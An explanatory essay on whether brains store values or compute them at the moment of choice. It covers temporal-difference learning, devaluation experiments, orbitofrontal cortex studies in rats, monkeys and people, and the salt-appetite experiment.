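# Are values in the brain stored or worked out at the moment of choice?

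## Two ways a brain could know what something is worth

In most accounts of how animals and people choose, the brain estimates how good each option is. Psychologists and neuroscientists call that estimate a value, and they disagree about where it comes from. The brain might keep a running score for each option, based on past rewards, and look it up when the option appears again. Or it might store knowledge about the world (this lever brings pellets, and pellets are good when one is hungry) and use it to work out a value at the moment of choice.

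A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an option or situation is. The brain builds it from past rewards and uses it without checking what the reward was or what it is worth now. The brain computes an inferred value when it needs one, from a learned model of what leads to what and from what the outcomes are worth now. In reinforcement learning theory, the mathematics of learning from reward, learning and choice are "model-free" if they rely on cached values and "model-based" if they use a model of the world.

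### Thorndike and Tolman

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike watched cats learn to escape from latched boxes. He later summarized his observations in the law of effect: an action that brings satisfaction in a situation becomes more likely in that situation, and one that brings discomfort becomes less likely. The law doesn't require the cat to know what its action brings about. Stimulus-response theorists took a similar approach for the first half of the twentieth century. Dolan and Dayan recount in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) that these theorists' favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard, in which learning strengthens the lines from incoming sensations to outgoing movements.

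Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes, thought this account far too simple. He argued that a rat learns a "cognitive map" of the maze's layout and uses it to find its way. Some of the best evidence came from latent learning, in which rats that had wandered through a maze with no reward in it later learned the route to food faster than rats new to the maze. Rats also paused at junctions and looked back and forth. Those that did this more were better learners, and the pausing faded with practice, which suggested a shift from searching a map to something more automatic.

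The question was hard to settle with mazes because an experimenter has little control over which sights and smells reach a running rat, and navigation may depend on brain mechanisms specialized for geometry. Later researchers mostly switched to levers and food trays.

The idea of a cached value comes from Thorndike's law of effect but differs from it. Under the law, reward strengthens a tendency to act, and that tendency need not have a numerical value attached. Some researchers now think habits are tendencies without such values.

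### The cached value

Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet, and let the pellet be worth 10 on some arbitrary scale. Let V be the cached value of pressing, which starts at 0, and let r be the reward that arrives. The rat needs a rule that moves V towards what pressing really yields. One way to get such a rule is to treat the squared gap (r − V)² as a cost and to move V a little way downhill on it. The slope of the cost with respect to V is −2(r − V), so a downhill step is proportional to r − V:

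V ← V + α(r − V)

The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the rat received and what it expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is used in the correction. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020) give the same error-correcting rule as the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning. The central idea of that model is that animals learn only when something surprises them.

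With a learning rate of 0.2, the first pellet raises V from 0 to 2. The remaining gap is 8, so the second pellet raises V by 1.6 to 3.6, and the third raises it to 4.88. Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so after n trials V = 10(1 − 0.8ⁿ). After ten trials, the cached value is about 8.9.

Multiplying the rule out shows that V is a weighted average of past rewards, with a weight of 0.2 on the latest, 0.16 on the one before, 0.128 on the one before that, and so on. V contains no information about what the rewards were. If the rat liked pellets and sugar water equally, ten pellets would produce the same V as ten sips of sugar water.

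Rewards often come at the end of a chain of events, and the simple rule has no way to credit the earlier links. Temporal-difference learning extends it. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives the extension from a definition: the value of a situation s is the sum of the rewards one can expect from there on, with each reward shrunk by a factor γ (at most 1) for every step of delay. Pull the first reward out of that sum, and what remains is γ times the value of the next situation, s′. Correct values must therefore satisfy

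V(s) = expected r + γ × expected V(s′)

Values that are still settling do not satisfy it, and the mismatch at a single step supplies the error for learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and then V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The next prediction, V(s′), stands in for all the rewards that have not yet arrived. When nothing follows, V(s′) is 0 and the rule reduces to the simple one.

The lever task is a chain of this kind, since the rat presses the lever and then goes to a tray to eat. With α still at 0.2 and γ set to 1, the tray's value rises to 2 on the first trial, while the lever's stays at 0 because the tray was still worth nothing when the rat turned to it. On the second trial the lever's value rises by a fifth of the tray's 2, to 0.4. Value spreads back from the reward one step at a time, so after ten trials the tray is at 8.9 and the lever only at 6.2. Neuroscientists became very interested in this scheme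 because certain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, appeared to fire in proportion to δ, though Jensen notes that the simple version of this account has been challenged.

Latent learning is hard to explain with these equations. In a maze without food, every reward is 0 and every value starts at 0, so δ is 0 at every step, and a rat that could only cache values would learn nothing from exploring.

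### The inferred value

A rat that infers has to store two other things. One is how likely each outcome o is after an action a, written p(o | a). The other is what each outcome is worth to it at present, written w(o). An action is worth the average of what it may bring, with each outcome weighted by its chance, so at the moment of choice the rat needs the sum

inferred value of a = Σ p(o | a) × w(o)

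taken over all the outcomes. If the lever always delivers a pellet (and the rat has learned as much), the sum is 1 × 10 = 10. If the lever jams one time in five, it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. For a chain of events the rat repeats the calculation at each link: the worth of an intermediate situation is the value of the best action available there, which depends on the situations after that. Because the possibilities branch, researchers call this tree search.

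For simplicity, we again treat the lever as a single step, with a cached value of 8.9. The rat eats the same pellets in a different cage, with no lever in sight, and then falls ill. The pellets become worthless to it, so w(pellet) drops to 0, and the inferred value of pressing is now 1 × 0 = 0. The cached value is still 8.9, because the rule changes V only when the rat presses the lever and finds out what follows.

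An animal can also infer the value of things it has never tried. *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* gives the example of a monkey that finds its banana ripe and concludes that the other bananas nearby are ripe too.

Inferred value is narrower than constructed value, which is any value the brain computes at the time of choice. A diner has no stored value for an unfamiliar dish, but may still judge it by how sweet and rich it looks, or by remembering a few similar meals. Neither method requires a model of what leads to what, so the resulting value is constructed but not inferred. An experiment can therefore rule out a stored value without showing which computation the brain used instead.

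### What each one costs

Reading a cached value takes one step, however long the chain of events behind it, but the value becomes outdated when the world changes, as the lever's did. Inference adjusts at once, but a rat that looked ten steps ahead with three options at each step would face 59,049 possible sequences. Dolan and Dayan point out that the load on working memory soon becomes unrealistic as the number of steps grows. In Jensen's simulations of a small grid with a goal and a cliff, the agent that planned needed less experience to find a good route than the agent that cached values, but far more computing time per attempt.

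In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan argued from this trade-off, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, that a brain should have both a planner and a cache. A planner makes better use of scarce experience, because a single new fact about the world changes its value for every action that depends on that fact, whereas a cache has to update its stored values one step at a time. But each step of the planner's search adds some error, and looking up a stored value does not. In their simulations of a rat with one lever and one food, the planner's estimate of the value of pressing the lever was more certain early in training, and the cache's was more certain later. They proposed that the brain follows whichever estimate is more certain for the action at hand. The proposal fits the broad pattern of results from rats, though they did not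 aim for a close numerical fit. For simplicity, it treats the two systems as strictly separate, but workable schemes exist that store part of the answer and compute the rest.

### Making the two values disagree

As long as nothing changes, a well-trained rat will press the lever whether it relies on a cache or a model, so watching it won't reveal which it uses. To find out, the experimenter has to change something so that the cached and inferred values differ, then test the animal before new experience can correct the cache. Nearly every experiment in this debate uses some version of this method.

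If the rat could go on earning the spoiled pellets, its cache would fall from 8.9 to 7.1 after one, to 5.7 after two, and below 1 after ten. A rat that stopped pressing at that point might only have updated a stored number. Daw and colleagues explain that researchers therefore run the test without delivering any food, a procedure known as a probe test or a test in extinction. Unrewarded presses also lower the cache, but they do so in the same way whether or not the experimenter has spoiled the food, so an early difference between spoiled and unspoiled cases must have another source. For a similar reason, the spoiling has to happen away from the lever.

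Lowering the worth of a food is only one way to make cached and computed values differ. An experimenter can also change the link between action and outcome, such as by giving the food just as often when the rat does not press, or change what the animal's body needs. To create a difference in the other direction, an experimenter can use a cue that has no cached value because it has never come before a reward, but whose value the animal could infer.

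A rat that stops pressing at once must have used something beyond the lever's old cached value. It may have worked out the new value at the moment of choice, but its brain might instead have revised its stored values between the illness and the test. A rat that keeps pressing may be using an outdated stored value, but it may also have a tendency to press that doesn't depend on any value, or it may never have connected the spoiled pellets with the lever.

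### The orbitofrontal cortex, and what a lesion can show

Much of the work on where the brain does this concerns the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. One long-standing theory holds that it represents economic value, a single number on a common scale that lets an animal compare unlike goods. The recordings behind this theory, reviewed in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, include those of neurons in monkeys that track the value of what is on offer, and of neurons that respond less to the smell of a food once the animal has eaten its fill of it. Jones, Esber and colleagues (2012) made a narrower claim, stated in their title, *Orbitofrontal cortex supports behavior and learning using inferred but not cached values*, and much of the later argument has been about whether they were right.

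Recordings cannot decide between these views, since a neuron may track value without the animal's choice depending on it. Researchers therefore interfere with a brain region, either by damaging it permanently (a lesion) or by silencing it temporarily with a drug, light or a designed receptor (inactivation). Bell and Bultitude (2018) explain in *Methods matter* that a dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs task A but spares task B, is much more convincing if damage to another region impairs B but spares A, because the first result then can't be explained by A being the harder task.

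The best-known warning about this method comes from the OFC itself. For decades, studies found that monkeys with OFC lesions were slow to switch when the experimenter swapped which of two objects hid food, and showed little fear of toy snakes. Surgeons had made those lesions by suction, which also tears nerve fibres that pass through the area. In 2013, Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues instead injected seven monkeys with a toxin that kills cells but spares passing fibres (*Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating*). The toxin destroyed about 77% of the OFC on average, yet the monkeys switched as readily as 12 intact ones and feared the snakes as much. Removing a thin strip at the back of the OFC by suction was enough to produce both deficits in three monkeys. Like monkeys with suction lesions, however, the injected monkeys failed to adjust their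 choices properly when a food lost its worth. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues have since identified some of the fibres that suction cuts, which carry the messenger acetylcholine to the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region (*Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, 2024).

Permanent lesions also give the rest of the brain time to compensate, so a region that normally does a job can look dispensable. Temporary inactivation avoids that problem, but the deficit it causes may come from disrupting other regions that depend on the silenced one. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug severely impaired the skill, even though rats keep the skill after permanent loss of the same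 area. In songbirds, the team found that a similar mismatch arose because sudden loss of input from one area disrupted a second area downstream, which then recovered within days.

Finding no deficit after disrupting the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) is also ambiguous. *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions*, a study in people, raises the possibility that the OFC computes inferred values all the time, and that disrupting it has no visible effect when a cached value elsewhere in the brain would lead to the same choice.

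Even a clear deficit in inference does not show which part of the calculation has failed. The animal may have lost the probabilities, the current value of the outcomes, or the ability to combine them, and its behaviour could look the same in each case. Silencing a region at different moments can help narrow this down. Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, did this with two parts of the monkey OFC. The rear part had to be active while the monkey ate its fill of a food, but not afterwards. The front part had to be active when the monkey chose, but not during the meal. A permanent lesion of the whole region would not have separated these two contributions.

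## When a food loses its worth: devaluation in rats, monkeys and people

Psychologists call the spoiling of the pellets devaluation. Adams and Dickinson developed the standard experiment with rats in the early 1980s, and most of the evidence on habits comes from later versions of it.

The experiment has three stages. First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then fetch a food pellet from a tray. The experimenter then devalues the pellets, usually in the rat's home cage. In the satiety version, the rat eats as many pellets as it wants, after which it has little interest in pellets but will still eat other foods. In the illness version, the rat eats some pellets and the experimenter injects it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so the rat later refuses them. Finally, in the probe test, the rat gets its lever back, and the experimenter compares its pressing with that of rats whose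 pellets were not devalued. If the rat has learned one action for pellets and another for sugar water, the experimenter can instead compare how often it performs each action.

Drummond and Niv (2024) describe what Tolman's and Thorndike's theories predict. If a rat has learned that pressing brings pellets, as Tolman held, it should press less when the pellets lose their worth or when pressing no longer brings them. If reward has only strengthened a tendency to press, as in Thorndike's law, neither change should affect pressing at first. A cached value leads to the same prediction as Thorndike's law, so the test can't distinguish between them.

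### Rats that keep pressing

Rats press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training, but keep pressing for it after extensive training. Dickinson and his co-workers were the first to show this change, and researchers have since used insensitivity to devaluation as their working definition of a habit.

Long training doesn't always have this effect. Daw and colleagues point to rats that learned two actions for two different foods and stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. An action's place in the sequence leading to food may matter too, since overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for a devalued food still made fewer visits to the food tray. The evidence on tray visits is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues used, the drop in visits reached significance only when they pooled the intact rats with two groups that had brain lesions, and few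 other published experiments had tested for it.

Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, keeps overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation, whereas damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's frontal lobe, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. The striatal result counts against the idea that rats forget what the lever is for over long training. Rats with this damage had trained just as long, but they stopped pressing when the food was devalued, so they must still have known what the lever was for.

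### Why the cache might take over

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain follows whichever system is less uncertain, which would explain all of these patterns. Uncertainty here means ignorance about an action's true value, not risk. A lever that delivers a reward exactly half the time is risky, but a rat with enough experience of it can be quite sure of that rate.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the argument goes. Let n be the number of past trials that still tell the rat something about the present, and let d be the number of steps from an action to the food. Suppose the cache needs four times as many trials as the planner to become equally certain, and each step of the planner's search adds a fixed error of 0.05:

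planner's uncertainty = 1/n + 0.05d

cache's uncertainty = 4/n

The cache is more certain than the other system when 3/n < 0.05d, where d is the number of steps to the food. The lever is two steps away (press, then visit the tray), so the cache takes over once n passes 30, which is the overtraining effect.

Both systems allow for change in the world by gradually discounting old trials, so n cannot grow forever. Suppose it levels off at 40. For the tray, one step from the food, the cache would take over only if n passed 60, so the planner stays in control. With two actions and two foods, the rat has to divide its experience between them. If n then levels off at 20 for each action, it never reaches the 30 the cache needs to take over the lever, and pressing stays sensitive to devaluation.

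The simulations used approximate Bayesian versions of both learning rules, but the same factors drove the results. The account explains three findings with one rule. However, Daw and colleagues built it with those findings in mind, and a habit system that strengthens a tendency to act with each repetition, without storing a value, would also explain the basic overtraining effect.

### Overtraining people

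If repetition turns actions into habits in rats, it should do the same in people. Until 2018 the evidence that it does came from one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Their 31 participants spent either one day or three pressing keys for two snacks when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did. Activity in the posterior putamen, part of the striatum, also rose with repetition.

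de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five attempts to produce habits by longer training, which they had made between 2011 and 2016. In the first, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two training trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. The second attempt replaced shocks with loud noise, the third used a task with rewards, and the last two repeated the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five, although the groups were larger than in the original experiment (at least 24 people each).

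This is a difficulty for any theory in which repetition alone produces habits, but a less direct problem for arbitration by uncertainty. Tricomi and colleagues gave people two responses for two snacks, which is close to the arrangement that keeps overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation. If arbitration by uncertainty is right, the failed replications are roughly what we should expect, and the original success is the surprising result.

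Later experiments have had mixed results. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile phone game that people played at their own pace in daily life. Longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation, but the more engaged players, who got more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain sensitive. An exploratory analysis in the same paper linked model-free learning to sensitive behaviour rather than to habits, the reverse of what most researchers would predict.

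Another way to look for habits is to change the link between action and reward, so that responding now prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that this method did not reveal habits either.

Even when people keep responding for a devalued food, they may not be acting out of habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation procedure can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps but would still enjoy a few more has a good reason to press for them. de Wit and colleagues raise a similar problem for research on psychiatric patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, often respond for devalued outcomes, but the cause could be poor goal-directed control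 rather than unusually strong habits.

### Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex

Gallagher, McMahan and Schoenbaum (1999) used the method to study the OFC, with a cue for food instead of a lever. Rats learned to approach the food cup when the cue came on, and the experimenters then paired the food with illness. Intact rats approached the cup less after this, but rats with OFC lesions did not reduce their approaches appropriately.

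The lesioned rats still knew the food was bad when it was in front of them. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and Outcome Expectancies* (2011) emphasizes that animals with OFC damage readily refuse a food that has made them ill or that they have eaten their fill of. But they don't use that knowledge when they have only a cue to go on.

Ostlund and Balleine (2007), however, found that rats with OFC lesions still adjusted their lever pressing after the food was devalued by satiety, and later work found the same with illness. So a rat can pass the classic devaluation test without a working OFC. The region's contribution to inferred value in rats seems to concern what cues predict more than what actions produce.

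The monkey version of the task also relies on cues. In the form used by Murray and colleagues, a monkey learns 60 pairs of images on a touchscreen. Choosing one image in each pair earns food, and choosing the other earns nothing. Half of the rewarded images bring one food, such as a peanut, and the rest bring another, such as an M&M. The monkey then eats its fill of one food and makes 30 choices, each between a peanut image and an M&M image.

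Unlike the rats, the monkeys get the food they choose during this test. That would normally let them relearn the images' values, but the test consists of 30 choices between two images, so each of the 60 rewarded images appears only once. A monkey that picks a peanut image and finds the peanut disappointing doesn't see that image again during the test. To avoid the other peanut images, it has to know that they also bring peanuts.

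Izquierdo and colleagues (2004) found that OFC lesions impaired this kind of adjustment in monkeys. Rudebeck and colleagues later found the same effect using a toxin that kills cells but spares passing fibres, so severed fibres do not explain the deficit. Not all frontal damage produces it. In *Dorsolateral prefrontal lesions do not impair tests of scene learning and decision-making*, three monkeys with damage to the upper side of the frontal lobe shifted their choices by about 18 objects on average, compared with 22 for three intact monkeys, a difference well within chance. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* compared damage to the lower side of the frontal lobe with damage to the OFC. Only the OFC group adjusted less than intact monkeys, although all the groups ate similar amounts during the meal.

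Patients provide some evidence too. Reber and colleagues (2017) reported that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that overlaps with the inner part of the OFC, were less able to adjust to devaluation. Natural injuries rarely follow anatomical borders, so this result can't show which part of the region matters.

### Silencing the brain during the meal or at the choice

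Researchers have also silenced regions temporarily at different stages of the task. The clearest result came from the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure connected with the OFC. In *GABAA-mediated inhibition of basolateral amygdala blocks reward devaluation in macaques*, Wellman and colleagues (2005) tested six monkeys with objects that stood for two foods. After a harmless saline injection, the monkeys shifted 30% of their preference away from objects for the food they had just eaten. Silencing the amygdala before the meal abolished this shift, but silencing it after the meal left a shift of 27%, close to normal. The amygdala therefore plays a part while the food is losing its worth, but seems unnecessary afterward.

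West and colleagues (2011) tried the same with the OFC and got a different result. Silencing it before the meal disrupted the adjustment, and so did silencing it only afterwards, at the time of choice. *The drive to strive*, a review of this work, cautions that the drug was still active at the test in both conditions, so the OFC might be necessary both for updating the food's worth and for choosing, or only for choosing.

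Murray and colleagues silenced the two parts of the OFC separately in five monkeys. The monkeys needed the rear part (area 13) during the meal and the front part (area 11) when they made the choice. The result for area 13 is hard to reconcile with West and colleagues' result, unless the infusions in that earlier study silenced area 11 too.

It is also puzzling that silencing area 11 before the meal had no effect on choice. The researchers report that an infusion before the meal silenced the tissue through both the meal and the choices, so it should have impaired choice, as silencing the area after the meal did. If the drug had largely worn off by the test, the proposed division of labour still fits the data. If it hadn't, the monkeys somehow chose normally without area 11 when it was already silent during the meal, which makes its role harder to state.

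In control tests, silencing either area did not change the monkeys' choices when they hadn't eaten beforehand. With area 11 silenced, four monkeys chose as accurately as usual among the 60 familiar pairs. When the experimenters offered the actual foods instead of images, monkeys with either area silenced still avoided the one they had just eaten.

*Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior* (Liu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 48 people. On the first day, participants learned which images came with a sweet or savoury food smell and which came with clean air. On the second day, they ate a meal that matched one of the smells, then chose between images for the two smells without receiving either smell. The researchers aimed magnetic pulses at a spot on the side of the frontal lobe whose activity was closely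 linked with either the front or the rear of the OFC, to disrupt the network centred on that part.

Disrupting the rear network before the meal made people more likely to choose images that brought the smell they were tired of, and this effect was significantly larger than in the group with front stimulation. They still rated that smell as less pleasant, just as lesioned monkeys still refuse the food itself. Disrupting the front network before the first day's learning also impaired choices on the second day. Liu and colleagues conclude that the front network helps people learn which image brings which smell, and the rear network helps them work out what an image is worth now.

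The second conclusion needs some care because the pulses came before the meal. In motor cortex their effect lasts about 50 minutes, so they may have disturbed the updating of the smell's value, the later choice, or both. Read this way, the results agree quite well with the monkeys', since in both species disrupting the rear before a meal does harm and disrupting the front does not. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker. Front stimulation before learning had a significant effect and rear stimulation did not, but the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.37).

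Some evidence from rats supports the idea that the OFC matters during learning. Costa, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex is necessary for forming* …, silenced the OFC while rats learned what cues predicted, and found that the rats later failed to adjust their responses selectively. One interpretation is that the rats had learned a model of the task that left out which outcome each cue brought. If so, an animal with an old OFC lesion might fail a devaluation test because it never learned which outcome to expect, rather than because it can't calculate values.

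The OFC's connections to other regions complicate the picture further. *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior* describes an experiment with two monkeys and sets of five images worth one to five drops of juice. Partway through a session, the order of values reversed, so the best image became the worst. The monkeys needed 30 to 50 trials to adapt with new images, but only three to five with images they had known for months. With the familiar images, they chose well even between ones they had not yet tried since the reversal.

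Silencing the OFC slowed both kinds of adjustment. Silencing only its connections to the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, made the monkeys slower to adapt to flips with new images. Silencing only its connections to the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, gave them trouble with flips of familiar images. These results conflict with the claim by Jones and colleagues that the OFC supports inferred values but not cached ones, at least if that claim is meant to apply to monkeys.

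However, "inference" has a limited meaning in this task. The model that best fitted the monkeys' behaviour with familiar images contains two sets of values, both learned in advance, and switches between them. A monkey could solve the task by storing both sets and inferring only which one applied. In devaluation there is no ready-made second set, but the researchers used it only at the end, to confirm that silencing the OFC still had an effect.

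### Is a sensitive choice an inferred one?

Researchers usually take sensitivity to devaluation as a sign that the animal computed the option's value when it chose. But the brain may instead have revised its stored values during the meal. As a monkey eats peanuts, the taste might remind it of the images that used to earn them, and its brain might lower the value stored for each image. At the test, the monkey would only have to retrieve the updated values.

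The amygdala evidence fits this idea to some extent. *Mediodorsal thalamus is required for discrete phases of goal-directed behavior in macaques* divides the monkeys' task into three steps: noticing that the food has lost value, linking its new value to the objects that stand for it, and choosing accordingly. It assigns the amygdala and area 13 to the middle step. If that step is complete by the end of the meal, much of the revaluation happens before the monkey is offered a choice.

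The best evidence against a purely stored answer comes from area 11. When Murray and colleagues silenced it after the meal, monkeys failed to avoid the images for the food they had eaten. Silencing it did not disturb choices among familiar pairs, or preferences between foods in monkeys that had not had the meal, so reading long-established values evidently doesn't require area 11. If the meal had simply overwritten those values, reading the new ones shouldn't require it either. The new values could still be stored if freshly revised values are more fragile than old ones, or if the brain holds them somewhere else at first, but a computation at the time of choice explains the result without either extra assumption.

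Experiments can also test cues that are linked to food only indirectly. In *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, rats responded to a cue that had never been followed by food, and devaluing the food still reduced the response.

In *Reward-specific satiety and reward-specific motivation*, Rolls, Zhang and Feng (2025) raise a different challenge by proposing that eating a food lowers its value through a simple change in the connections between neurons. In monkeys that have drunk their fill of glucose solution, some OFC neurons respond less to the taste of glucose but as strongly as before to blackcurrant juice. Neurons in the taste and visual areas that send signals to the OFC do not change their responses after a meal. Since the OFC neurons can still fire and their inputs are still active, Rolls and colleagues place the change in the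 synapses between the two. They suggest that nerve endings that have been active throughout a meal pass on a weaker signal, perhaps because they run low on transmitter. Endings that carry signals about other foods have not been active, so those foods keep their value.

On this account, a monkey can turn down a visible peanut without a model of what leads to what, because the sight of the peanut excites its value neurons less than before. Similarly, when experimenters feed an animal before an economic choice between foods or juices, a change in its preference may reflect a direct change in how its brain responds to the food.

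But the monkeys in the devaluation task choose between images, so the proposal needs a further step. If past rewards had built a direct connection from an image to the value neurons, that connection would be a cached value. The monkey does not look at the image during the meal, so the connection would not tire, and the image would seem as good as ever. For the image to lose value, it must first activate the brain's representation of peanuts, which then sends the signal through the tired synapses. This is a very short inference, from image to peanut and from peanut to present worth. Rolls and colleagues' mechanism would explain how w(peanut) falls, but p(peanut | image) would still have to be learned.

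Other evidence suggests that the mechanism is at best a partial explanation even for w. If the OFC were the only place where satiety lowers a food's value, monkeys without a working OFC should keep eating the food they are full of, or at least keep choosing it on sight. Murray and colleagues silenced one area, and their monkeys did neither. The other area was still working, but Rudebeck and colleagues destroyed most of the OFC in their monkeys, and a meal still lowered the worth of the food itself. Tired synapses are also a poor explanation for devaluation by illness, in which rats refuse a food because they fell ill after eating it, not because they have just eaten a lot of it. The rat results show that a food can lose its value in more than one way, but they don't refute the theory of Rolls and colleagues, who limit it to primates and consider rodents a poor guide to primate reward systems.

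## When the body's needs change: the salt experiment

Laboratory animals have been hungry and full many times, so an animal could hold two cached values for the same cue, one learned while hungry and one while full, and switch between them after a meal. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that this possibility is hard to exclude when the experimenter devalues a food by feeding the animal until it is full. By contrast, an adult rat may never have run short of sodium, because laboratory chow contains plenty of salt.

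Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a rat could suddenly come to want something it had only ever found disgusting. Rats will not normally drink very salty water, so they fitted 12 rats with a thin tube that delivered solutions into the mouth. When a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, the rat received a squirt of 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever was not followed by a squirt of either solution.

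The rats got the squirts no matter how they responded to the levers. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome that its response doesn't affect. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats one night with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, before any of the rats had tasted salt in the new state, they went to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

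The rats' response to the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to find levers attractive, but that would not explain why only the salt lever became more attractive.

Later that day the salt squirts resumed, and the rats licked their lips and paws as they would for a pleasant taste. These reactions were 40 times as frequent as on any previous day. The experimenters then gave the rats free access to salt for several days, until their sodium returned to normal, and showed them the lever again without liquid. The rats partly went back to avoiding it. Their latest squirts of the strong solution had been pleasant, so if the lever's value were built from past squirts, it should have gone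 up, if anything.

### Why a cached value predicts avoidance

Suppose a salt squirt is worth −10 to a rat with normal sodium. With a learning rate of 0.2, the lever's cached value is almost exactly −10 after 50 pairings. The injections do not change this value, so the rat should back away when the lever first appears in the test.

Further presentations without liquid would only move the cached value towards zero, never past it. Each one counts as a reward of 0, so the value would climb to −8, then −6.4, and so on. Even if the rats had been given salt in the test and it was now worth +10, the cached value would have turned positive only after the fourth squirt.

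Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, consider a cache that stores a separate value for each combination of cue and bodily state. This would solve the problem with hunger and satiety, but a rat that has never been short of sodium would have no values stored for sodium deficiency.

The brain might also have revised its stored values during the night after the injections. But to raise the value of the salt lever without changing the other two, it would need a record of which lever came before salt, and a cached value doesn't contain that information.

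### Rescaling a stored value

Before this experiment, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) had proposed a formula for sudden changes of this kind in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Incentive salience is their name for a cue's power to attract an animal and make it want what the cue predicts. They treat this as separate from the pleasure of the reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the underlying idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. Bindra proposed in the 1970s that cues take on some of the motivating features of their rewards, and Toates added in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the present state of the body.

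The formula takes the temporal-difference value of a situation and adjusts the immediate reward in it, r, by a bodily factor κ (kappa), which is always positive. If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and nothing changes. A greater need makes κ larger than 1 and satiety makes it smaller. The adjustment comes in two versions:

adjusted reward = r × κ, or adjusted reward = r + log κ

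In one illustration, the learned value of very salty water levels off at −1.3. Multiplying by a κ of 5 gives −6.5, so a rat in great need of salt would avoid the lever more than before. A κ of 0.1 gives −0.13, and the result stays negative for any positive κ.

Adding the logarithm of κ can turn a negative value positive. With κ at 5, the natural logarithm is about 1.61 and the adjusted value is −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, so the lever becomes mildly attractive. With κ at 2, the adjusted value is still negative, at −0.61. It becomes positive once κ passes about 3.7.

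Zhang and colleagues could have allowed κ to be negative instead, but this would reverse the animal's preferences. If three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes them worth 1, 2 and 3, so the most disgusting solution becomes the best. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the order. They argue that addition is closer to what happens in real reversals.

So the additive version fits the salt result, but the modeller has to choose it because the sign reversed. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* offers a single formula that doesn't require this choice. Let m be how far the body is below its ideal level of some nutrient, and let r now be the amount a squirt delivers. If a shortfall of m is as bad as m²/2, the squirt reduces the badness to (m − r)²/2, and its worth is the difference:

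worth = m²/2 − (m − r)²/2 = mr − r²/2

In the paper's simulation of an earlier salt experiment, r is 0.5. The squirt is worth −0.025 to an animal close to its ideal level (m = 0.2), because it overshoots that level, and 0.875 to a depleted animal (m = 2). According to the same paper, additive κ also fits poorly with dopamine recordings from rats that learned a salt cue while their sodium was normal.

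### The lever has to stand for salt

A more basic difficulty is how the brain applies κ to the right lever. If it added 1.61 to the value of every cue, the third lever would become attractive too. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving each appetite its own κ, which acts mainly on cues for that appetite's reward.

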